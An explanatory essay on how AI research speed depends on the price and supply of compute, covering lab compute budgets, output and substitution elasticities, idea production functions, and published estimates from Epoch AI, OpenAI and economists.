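# How sensitive AI research speed is to the price and supply of compute

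## What does it mean for AI research to be sensitive to compute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has two main inputs, the work of researchers and computing power (called compute). Engineers measure compute by the number of arithmetic operations performed or the number of chips available to perform them. AI research is sensitive to compute to the extent that it slows when compute becomes scarcer or more expensive. This sensitivity matters to governments that restrict exports of AI chips or put tariffs on them. It also matters to anyone who forecasts AI progress, since the largest developers rely heavily on outside investment, which a recession could shrink.

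How sensitive AI research is to compute depends on how much compute a laboratory still has for research after a shock to price or supply, and on how much more slowly its research goes with that smaller amount. The first depends mostly on the laboratory's finances and suppliers, and the second depends on how research works.

### What a laboratory does with compute

A laboratory that builds large AI models uses compute in four ways. Experimental compute goes to training models at various scales to see whether a change helps, generating artificial training data, and training models that the company never releases. Training compute goes to the final run that produces a released model. Research inference compute goes to running AI models that do research work themselves, chiefly coding agents ("inference" means running a trained model). The remaining compute serves customers. R&D compute is the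 sum of the first three, though older studies leave out research inference.

The best-known split of an AI company's compute spending is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors to estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference for customers. It also estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million, or 10% of R&D compute spending.

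That 10% is a rough estimate. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI multiplied an estimated number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and an hourly rental price ($1.50 to $3). The low values give $130 million for this one run and the high values give $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the R&D total.

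Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those disclosures with the likely cost of training the models each company had released. To estimate that cost, they divided the operations in each training run by the number a chip performs in an hour at realistic utilisation, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price.

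| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training compute Denain and Wu could only estimate within a wide range. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. The shares also measure spending, not operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often, either between runs or after a job fails, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

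Denain and Wu tested one possible explanation for the differences, which is that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, skip many experiments and put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this explanation and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

If a laboratory with OpenAI's 2024 split lost a fifth of its R&D compute, most of the cut would have to fall on experiments, because cancelling every final training run would free only a tenth of that compute. Researchers cannot easily do without large experiments either, because many ideas that help a small model fail in a big one. Anson Ho of Epoch AI makes this point in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), citing Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI. Ho adds that training by human feedback would probably have been a waste of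 time on a model as small as GPT-2.

Research inference has grown from almost nothing. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced a model family in July, reported that the share of the company's research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, but OpenAI did not give its present level, which could be 5% or 50%. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. In October, Epoch AI's page *Leading AI companies* estimated that this usage was doubling roughly every month. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points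 out that no laboratory has published what fraction of its research spending goes to inference.

Agents also change which parts of research use compute. OpenAI divides research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing results and communicating them. Researchers used to need large amounts of compute mainly to run experiments, but now they also use it to write code and interpret results. High-level planning is still a tiny part of what the agents produce.

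The share of compute that goes to serving customers changes over time. Serving customers took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), about half of its compute in 2025. Most of Anthropic's $6.8 billion compute bill for 2025 still went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

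### Three elasticities

An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1% and everything else stays the same. Discussions of compute use three elasticities that are easy to confuse.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the compute a laboratory buys when the price rises by 1%. If the price rises by 10% and the laboratory buys 5% less, its elasticity is −0.5. A laboratory with a fixed compute budget has an elasticity of −1, so if the price rises by 10%, it can buy about 9% less compute.

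The output elasticity of compute is the percentage change in research effort when compute rises by 1% and the researchers stay the same. Research effort here means a single index that combines researchers and the compute they use. With an illustrative elasticity of 0.6, doubling compute raises research effort by 52%, because 2^0.6 is 1.52, and cutting compute by 10% lowers it by about 6%.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily researchers and compute replace each other. Below 1 they are complements, like a lorry and its driver, and above 1 they are substitutes. For example, a laboratory might lose 0.5% of its research effort if it lost either 1% of its compute or 1% of its researchers. The usual assumption is that σ stays constant as the mix of the two changes. If the laboratory's compute is then halved, it can restore its research effort by hiring 67% more researchers if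 σ is 2, or by doubling its researchers if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, no number of researchers is enough.

The output elasticity was 0.5 in all three cases before the halving, so it could not be used to tell them apart. It describes the effect of a small change from the laboratory's current position, while σ governs the effect of a large one. After the halving, with σ at 0.5, the output elasticity of compute rises to 0.67, and each further loss does more damage than the one before. With σ at 2, it falls to 0.41. Researchers disagree about which of these cases resembles real AI research.

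Price elasticity measures how purchases respond to price, not how research responds to those purchases. A lab can therefore buy nearly as much compute after a price rise even if its research speed depends heavily on how much compute it has. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly three times its 2025 budget. If compute became 25% more expensive and OpenAI's budget stayed the same, it would still get about 2.4 times as much compute as the year before, and someone looking only at its chip count would see no slowdown. If investors or customers covered the extra cost, OpenAI would buy everything it had planned, and its price elasticity would be close to zero.

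Suppose a rule took away a fifth of an AI company's chips. With an output elasticity of 0.6 and the same staff, its research effort would fall by about 12%, however much money it had. A company that gets a lot of research out of each chip also has good reason to pay more for it.

Compute budgets have grown fast enough to hide the effects of large price changes. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In July 2026 OpenAI described a world in which demand for models grows faster than computing capacity. When chips and data centres are scarce, a company is limited more by how many it can get than by their price.

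If a shock works through price, the two elasticities multiply. A price elasticity of −0.5 and an output elasticity of 0.6 give −0.3, so a 10% rise in price lowers research effort by about 3%, assuming the laboratory doesn't replace any compute with people.

### From research effort to better algorithms

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into progress. Charles I. Jones published a version in 1995 to describe economic growth that comes from research, with researchers as the only input. Studies of AI put research effort in their place:

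dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

- A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. It doubles when the same result takes half the compute. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- K is the compute that goes into research and L is the work of researchers. F is the function that combines them into research effort, so the output elasticity of compute and σ are both properties of F.
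- λ governs how much faster progress goes when more research happens at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed. If λ is 0.5, it gives only 41% more, for instance because several teams test the same idea.
- φ governs how past progress affects present progress. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones; a negative φ means that the easy discoveries have gone and each new one adds less.
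- θ is a constant that sets the scale.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, θ·A^(φ−1)·F^λ, which makes 1 the important threshold for φ. When φ is below 1, the exponent φ−1 is negative, so the growth rate falls as A rises unless research effort rises too. This is what economists mean when they write that ideas get harder to find.

If φ is 0 and research effort stays constant, for example, A grows by the same absolute amount every year. If it goes from 1 to 2 in the first year, it takes two more years to reach 4 and another four to reach 8. If φ were 1, each doubling would take a year, and if φ were above 1, each doubling would take less time than the last, even with constant research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that put φ well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and below 1 in software and AI algorithms. This leaves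 out the separate feedback that arises when better AI systems do research themselves.

With φ below 1, steady progress needs growing effort. The returns to research, r = λ/(1−φ), is the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency that follow in the long run from one doubling of cumulative research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1. They take algorithmic efficiency and research effort to each triple every year, though they had to assume the figure for effort because laboratories do not publish how they divide their spending. With r at 1, if research effort only doubled each year, algorithmic efficiency would eventually only double each year too. Growth in compute has thus helped keep algorithmic progress steady, and a lasting fall in that growth slows progress even if the amount of compute never declines.

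K is the equation's roughest simplification because it combines compute for experiments with compute for research agents, and the two may well respond differently to a shortage. Cunningham and colleagues treat them as separate inputs to research effort (and use K for inference compute alone). They also doubt that anyone knows the right form for combining human researchers, AI capability and experimental compute.

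### Algorithmic efficiency and capability

Better algorithms are only one source of better models. Capability is what a model can do. Researchers measure it with, for example, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or the time horizon used by the evaluator METR. The time horizon is the length of task an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a lab needs less training compute to reach a given capability. A company that doubles its algorithmic efficiency and halves its training compute could end up with a model no better than its last.

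Effective compute is the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. A run of 10^25 operations with algorithms twice as efficient has the same effective compute as a run of 2×10^25 operations with the old ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Ho's personal best guess for the gains from everything that goes into training, including better data, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

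Training compute has grown four- to fivefold each year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it accounts for about two-fifths of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings, and larger training runs account for the rest. If it rises tenfold each year, it accounts for about three-fifths. The uncertainty about how fast algorithmic efficiency grows is therefore large enough to change which source contributes more.

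A third way of improving AI models has emerged since these measures came into use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come after the initial training, from refining models for particular tasks and from letting them use more compute when answering. Effective compute measures only part of this improvement. Using it also means assuming that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale of training, which some experiments contradict.

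### From a shock to capability

A change in the price or supply of compute affects the amount of compute used for research, which affects research effort, then algorithmic efficiency, and finally AI capability. Each step has its own uncertainty.

How much a compute shock reduces a lab's research compute depends on how the lab divides the loss between research and customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and customers in 2025. If a company like that lost 20% of its compute and fully protected its customers, its R&D compute would fall by 40%. If it spread the loss evenly, R&D compute would fall by 20%. If customers bore the whole loss, R&D compute would not fall, but research would lose the revenue those customers bring in. Labs can easily move chips between uses. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems after early signs that the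 model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the chips allotted to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59%, and larger allotments to other models offset about 85% of the drop.

How much a cut in research compute reduces research effort depends on the output elasticity if the cut is small, and also on σ if it is large. The idea production function then links research effort to algorithmic efficiency. Finally, algorithmic efficiency combines with training compute. The shock may also have reduced training compute directly, an effect that bypasses research and is easy to overlook.

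Suppose a one-off cut removes 20% of a laboratory's R&D compute, which afterwards grows as fast as before. Assume an output elasticity of 0.6, with λ and r both equal to 1. If the laboratory cuts compute for experiments and final training runs by 20% each, research effort falls by about 12%. Algorithmic progress slows at first, then returns to its old growth rate, leaving algorithmic efficiency about 12% below where it would have been. Training compute is also 20% lower, so effective compute is down by 30%. On the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, that loss lowers the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 2.3 points, a little over twice the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Slower research accounts for about three-eighths of the loss, and the smaller training run for the rest.

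The same laboratory could instead keep its final training runs at full size. If those runs use a tenth of its R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, its experiments have to shrink by 22% instead of 20%. Algorithmic efficiency then ends up 14% lower, training compute stays the same, and the index falls by about one point.

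## How much more research does more compute buy?

Economists estimate the output elasticity of compute in two main ways. They infer it from how a laboratory divides its research budget between compute and people, or they compare the progress made by past projects that used different amounts of compute. OpenAI's budget suggests an elasticity of about two thirds, while computer vision projects suggest about one third. If a laboratory loses 10% of its compute and keeps its staff, its research effort falls by about 7% with the higher elasticity and by less than 4% with the lower one.

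### Reading the elasticity from a budget

Suppose a laboratory spends $67 million on compute and $33 million on researchers, and no other split of the money would produce more research. Then the last dollar spent on compute added as much research as the last dollar spent on researchers, because otherwise the laboratory could have got more research by moving a dollar from one to the other.

An extra 1% of compute would cost this laboratory $670,000, and an extra 1% of researchers would cost $330,000. An extra dollar adds the same amount of research effort whether it is spent on compute or researchers, so the extra compute adds about twice as much as the extra researchers. If 1% more of both raises research effort by 1%, compute contributes 0.67 percentage points and researchers contribute 0.33, so the elasticities equal the shares of spending.

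Cunningham and colleagues give the general proof. Here K is compute, L is researchers, F is research effort, and p_K and p_L are the prices of compute and researchers.

1. The laboratory minimises its cost, p_K·K + p_L·L, for a chosen level of F. At the minimum, p_K = μ·∂F/∂K and p_L = μ·∂F/∂L, where μ is the cost of one more unit of research effort.
2. Multiplying these equations by K and L gives spending on compute, μ·K·∂F/∂K, and spending on researchers, μ·L·∂F/∂L.
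3. Compute's share of the total is K·∂F/∂K divided by (K·∂F/∂K + L·∂F/∂L), because μ cancels.
4. If doubling both inputs doubles F, the bottom of that fraction equals F. This is Euler's theorem.
5. The share is therefore (∂F/∂K)·(K/F), which is the definition of the output elasticity of compute.

Step 4 is harmless, though it looks like a strong assumption. Research effort is an index with no natural unit, so any waste that comes with size can go into λ, the parameter for how much faster progress goes when more research happens at once. The proof also works for any σ, although the share stays the same after a large change in compute only if σ is 1. Step 1 is the weak point, because managers do not know exactly what another chip or researcher would add, and their budgets reflect what they believe it would add.

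Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied this method to OpenAI in a 2025 article for Epoch AI. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share was 59%. When they counted only research staff, included equity pay and used a broader measure of R&D, the share rose to about 75%. Their central estimate, 0.67, is the average of the two. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier Epoch AI study, by Ben Cottier and others, in which researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models, which is consistent with that estimate.

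Compute's share of spending depends on which compute counts as research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in total, five times the figure in the 59% calculation. With the same $700 million in salaries, compute's share would be 88%, which is too high because the calculation leaves out equity pay.

### What one more chip is worth

The proof depends on what a laboratory would pay for one more chip, but company accounts record what it paid for all of them. When chips are scarce, a laboratory may be unable to buy more at the going price even though it would pay extra. Suppose it spends 60% of its budget on compute and would pay double for more. If compute is valued at that higher price, its share rises to 75%, so the recorded share understates the elasticity. Hoarding makes the recorded share overstate the elasticity, because chips that a company buys early, or to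 keep them from a rival, add to its spending but not yet to its research.

A discount is not a problem if the laboratory can buy as much as it likes at the lower price, since it will keep buying until the last chip is worth only the discounted price. It is a problem when the discount covers a fixed quantity, or when the supplier earns its return in some other way. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which is both its largest compute supplier and one of its investors. An investor can sell compute cheaply and profit through its shares instead.

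In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at a much higher price than it paid for its usual supply. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links this purchase to the company's move from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third. The purchase made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill that quarter, which was nearly $10 billion. The higher price is the right one for the cost-share method, even if the extra chips served customers, because the company could have used them for research.

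Anthropic's accounts also allow a rough estimate of compute's share of research spending. The research firm Sacra reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and the trade publication R&D World reports that its R&D expense in those six months was $9.74 billion. Assuming the R&D expense includes research compute, compute's share was 69% if research used three quarters of all compute, 46% if it used half, and at most 92% if it used everything. Ho and Whitfill's range for OpenAI falls inside these limits, but the limits are too wide to improve on it.

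Coding agents make it harder to separate compute from labor, because an agent may do work that a researcher would otherwise have done. OpenAI's median researcher was using $600 of inference a day at customer prices in August 2026, which would come to about $150,000 over 250 working days. Using a single compute share counts this spending as if it paid for experiments.

### From the compute share to returns to research

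Ho and Whitfill also used the compute share to estimate r, the returns to research. If algorithmic efficiency grows at a constant rate, the idea production function requires λ times the growth rate of research effort to equal (1−φ) times the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Since r is λ/(1−φ), it equals the second growth rate divided by the first:

r = g_A / (ε·g_K + (1−ε)·g_L)

Here ε is the output elasticity of compute, and g_A, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, compute and staff. Ho and Whitfill used continuous annual rates for the period since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a rate of 1.3 (3.7-fold a year), and its staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold). Ho and Whitfill used a rate of 1.1 (threefold) for algorithmic efficiency.

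r = 1.1 / (0.67×1.3 + 0.33×0.85) ≈ 0.95

The compute share hardly affects this result, because compute and staff grew at fairly similar rates. A share of 0.59 gives an r of 0.99, and a share of 0.75 gives 0.93. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of about 1 does not depend on the share, because they assume that staff and experimental compute both triple each year.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress matters much more. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, Ho's more recent best guess, r is 2. Using spending to measure compute, however, can overstate r. If each dollar bought 40% more computing power every year, for example, compute would have grown faster than spending and r would be about 0.8.

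OpenAI also benefits from research that it does not pay for. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which came to language models from computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so counting it would lower the estimated growth of inputs and raise r.

An r of 0.95 applies when compute and researchers double together. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve their own algorithms on a fixed stock of hardware, so only research labour would grow. Ho and Whitfill worked out this case with σ equal to 1, which makes research effort K^0.67·L^0.33, where K is compute and L is labour. Doubling the labour then raises research effort by only 26%, a third of a doubling on a log scale, and the returns to labour alone are 0.33×0.95, or about 0.3. If doubling algorithmic efficiency allowed a laboratory to run twice as many AI researchers,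 those researchers would produce only about a third of another doubling, and each later round would add less than the one before.

The same equation gives the effect of a compute shortfall on research if hiring doesn't adjust. The returns to compute alone are 0.67×0.95, or 0.64, close to the 0.6 in the earlier example of a one-off cut. Slower growth in compute holds research back more than a one-off cut does. If OpenAI's compute had grown 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold while hiring continued as before, algorithmic efficiency would eventually double each year instead of tripling.

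### Comparing past projects

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated the elasticity from research projects instead of budgets. They gathered 151 deep learning models that researchers had published between 2012 and 2021. The models performed one of two tasks: classifying images from a collection called ImageNet, or finding objects in pictures from another called MS COCO. The comparison needed three measurements for each model:

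- **Compute** was the number of operations in the final training run, which they worked out from details in the paper.
- **Scientists' contribution** was a score for the whole team. They trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to reduce the authors' track records to one number that predicted citations and the standing of the journal or conference. On papers outside the training set, the score explained more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as the h-index.
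- **Progress** was the improvement over the models that other researchers were using as baselines at the time. They measured it in odds, so a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%, which moves the odds from 3:1 to 4:1, counts as an improvement of one third.

They then fitted this equation, where g is the size of the improvement:

log g = (φ−1)·log A + β·log K + γ·log L + controls

A separate constant for each year replaces the term with A, the knowledge available to every team, so the estimates come from comparing papers from the same year. The ranges below cover versions of the equation with and without a time trend.

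| Task | Models | Elasticity to compute (β) | Elasticity to scientists (γ) | Implied compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 96 | 0.11–0.14 | 0.25–0.35 | 29–31% |
| Object detection | 40 | 0.25 | 0.32–0.35 | 41–44% |
| Both together | 136 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.28–0.30 | 34–37% |

On the pooled figures, a team with ten times the compute makes a 40% to 50% larger improvement. These elasticities measure progress, so each combines λ with an output elasticity. Dividing β by β+γ removes λ and gives the share of its budget that a cost-minimising laboratory would spend on compute. In American university science, equipment usually accounts for 3% to 20% of the budget.

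Besiroglu and colleagues also tested whether σ is 1, as their equation assumes. They added a term for the squared gap between log compute and log scientists, which should have no effect if σ is 1. Their estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1 and were slightly higher where they had the most data. The method is an approximation that becomes less reliable the further σ is from 1. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated σ at 0.7 to 0.8 for American research as a whole between 1968 and 2019, with patent applications as the output.

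The results held up when Besiroglu and colleagues dropped a few models at random or grouped papers into periods of six or eighteen months. The measurements are a bigger worry. The compute figure leaves out the trial runs before the final one, and this measurement error pushes the estimated elasticity down. Papers that report their compute probably used a lot of it and used it well, which pushes the estimate up. A larger training run also makes a model more accurate even without a new idea, so β mixes the benefit of research with the benefit of scale.

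This is an early result from a period when many vision projects were small compared with the work of today's language-model laboratories. A later estimate of the compute share, for OpenAI, is higher, but it is based on a budget rather than measured progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted a production function to data from AI companies, but their estimate of how easily research labor can replace compute depends on whether experiments must grow with the largest models.

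### Inputs that grow together

The effects of compute and researchers are much harder to separate when both have grown steadily for years. Progress could come from either, and more years of the same trend do not help. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows a severe case of this problem in data on American productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014. The correlation between the two series is 0.974, which makes 67 yearly observations about as useful for separating their effects as three independent ones. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The data still give a usable estimate of r if one assumes that research has some effect.

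They then estimated r for several kinds of software. For most of them they had only an average rate of progress, so they started from a very wide range of possible values for r and used that rate to narrow it.

| Field | Period | Estimate of r | 90% range | r from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
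| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

The research input in all four rows is the number of people who published papers on the subject. This leaves out compute, which matters most in the two AI fields. If compute grew faster than the number of authors, total research input did too, and the true r is lower than the table shows. These figures are therefore not directly comparable with the 0.95 for OpenAI.

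Computer chess offers much better data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024, and the number of tests completed each day. The number of tests is a closer measure of experimental compute than the number of researchers. They estimated λ at 0.39, which means doubling the number of daily tests made progress about 31% faster. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

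Dividing the 55% growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency by the 23% growth rate of its tests would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times as high. That shortcut is exact only when inputs and progress are both growing at steady rates. Ho and Whitfill used it for OpenAI, and so did Cunningham and colleagues. Nobody outside the AI labs has a detailed enough record of algorithmic progress in language models to check whether the shortcut is inaccurate there too.

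Even the chess result may not measure cause and effect. Contributors might run more tests when the program is improving quickly, just as an AI laboratory might give more compute to the ideas that look most promising. In both cases compute would appear more productive than it is. Economists usually address this by finding something that changes the inputs without otherwise affecting progress, but Erdil and colleagues found nothing suitable for chess. For an AI laboratory, a delayed chip delivery might work, or the laboratory could randomly assign compute budgets to its researchers, as Ho and Whitfill propose.

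## Can more or better researchers make up for missing compute?

A lab that loses compute can hire more researchers or get more out of the ones it has. How far this makes up for the loss depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. The only estimates of σ from leading AI companies are either near zero or well above 2, depending on how one measures compute. Much of the debate therefore relies on analogies with other industries and arguments about how research works.

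### The constant-elasticity function

Economists usually study substitution with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, in which σ stays the same however lopsided the mix of inputs becomes:

F(K, L) = [γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experimental compute, L is researchers' work and F is research effort, all measured relative to today, so each now equals 1. In these units, the weight γ is today's output elasticity of compute. The exponent ρ sets σ = 1/(1−ρ). The inputs are complements if ρ is negative and substitutes if it is positive. At ρ = 0, σ is 1 and the function becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ), the form that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ approaches 0 and research effort approaches the value of whichever input is scarcer.

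If γ is 2/3, as OpenAI's budget suggests, and ρ is −0.4 (σ = 0.71), a laboratory that loses half its compute but keeps its staff keeps 62% of its research effort. K^ρ is 0.5^−0.4, or 1.32. Two thirds of 1.32, plus one third for the unchanged researchers, is 1.21, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, or −2.5, gives 0.62.

| σ | Effort left after losing 10% of compute | After losing half | After losing nine tenths | Researchers needed to undo a halving | Researchers needed to undo a tenfold cut |
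|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 13 times as many | no number is enough |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 2.58 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 2.4 times as many | 4.5 times as many |

For a small cut in compute, compute's share of research costs is enough to estimate the loss of research effort, unless σ is exactly 0. A 10% cut lowers effort by 7% whether σ is 0.71 or 2.58. When σ is 0, compute becomes the scarcer input as soon as it falls, so effort drops by the full 10%. In a tenfold cut, σ matters much more. Research keeps almost a third of its effort if σ is 2.58, but only a tenth if σ is 0.

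The value of σ matters most for recovery. After compute is halved, the research effort left varies only from 0.62 to 0.65 of its old level across the last three rows, but restoring the old level takes between 2.4 and 13 times as many researchers. With σ at 0.71, hiring cannot restore the old level once a laboratory has lost more than 64% of its compute.

### What AI companies bought as compute got cheaper

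Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. Like the cost-share method, theirs assumes that a laboratory minimises its costs, so that the ratio between what one more unit of compute adds and what one more researcher adds equals the ratio of their prices. For a CES function this gives

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + σ·ln(γ/(1−γ))

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If wages rise by 10% relative to compute, a laboratory with σ at 2 moves to about 20% more compute per researcher, and one with σ at 0.5 moves to about 5% more. Plotting compute per researcher against relative prices, both in logarithms, gives a line whose slope is σ.

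The data consist of 27 company-year observations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 11 of them from DeepMind. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from sales or operations staff. Wages came from the accounts of DeepMind and, for its years as a nonprofit, OpenAI. For the other years and companies, they estimated wages from job postings, visa records and salary websites. The price of compute is the hourly rental rate of the chips each company probably used that year, divided by the operations those chips perform. They gave each company its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes within companies over time.

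The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies' compute per employee rose more than proportionally. This elasticity is unlikely to hold at every scale, because with a weight on compute (γ) of 2/3, it implies that a laboratory with no experimental compute would keep 17% of its research effort.

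### Counting experiments instead of operations

Whitfill and Wu suspected that operations were the wrong unit. A researcher preparing the next large model needs experiments of nearly its size, and each of those becomes more expensive as models grow. In a second version of the estimate they therefore replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run:

E = x·K/T

T is training compute, and x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. Whether small experiments predict large ones is a separate dispute. The new equation adds the term (1−σ)·ln T to the old one, and the resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments does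 not speed up research.

In both versions, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute, but the versions measure its price differently. The price of an operation fell sharply over the decade. If an input's share of spending rises even as it gets cheaper, buyers must be switching to it readily, which implies a σ above 1. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. On this measure, the rising share means that buyers were not switching away from compute enough to offset its higher price, which implies a σ below 1.

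Adding training compute to the equation moved the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10. The estimate should not have moved if the version with operations were right, so Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the version with experiments when they first posted the results. They warned, though, that the argument is far from airtight. If both versions are wrong, adding a term can make the estimate worse.

They also varied the sample and the method. Standard errors are in brackets.

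| Variation | Observations | σ with compute in operations | σ with compute in near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted price of compute | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

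Calculating the price of compute differently, as in the fifth row, lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes compute and researchers from strong substitutes to mild complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe all of these estimates as qualitatively similar. The estimate is sensitive to how the price is calculated because nearly all the variation in the data comes from one long fall in that price. For example, if better algorithms also let researchers do more with each operation, the price of useful compute fell faster than rental rates did, and the same rise in compute per employee implies a smaller response to price.

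The last row addresses another worry, that wages and compute use might both have risen because AI researchers became more productive. Whitfill and Wu replaced the companies' relative prices with a prediction based on local wages for skilled workers, which affect what a laboratory pays but presumably not how it does research. The results barely changed, though in the version with experiments the prediction is slightly weaker than economists normally accept.

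### The missing data on experiments

No AI company publishes its experimental compute for each year, so Whitfill and Wu had to estimate it. They assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute, the ratio the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI's 2024 spending.

Later figures from Denain and Wu (the same Cheryl Wu) are very different. For every dollar spent on final training runs, OpenAI spent about $9 on other R&D compute and the two Chinese companies spent more than $3. The 1:3 ratio implies 33 cents. OpenAI probably counted many large experiments as training in its accounts, which would explain most of the gap. The training totals are also too low. The method gives OpenAI roughly 1.3×10^25 operations of research compute in 2023 and 2024, which would have cost about $30 million to rent, but the company spent at least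 $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone.

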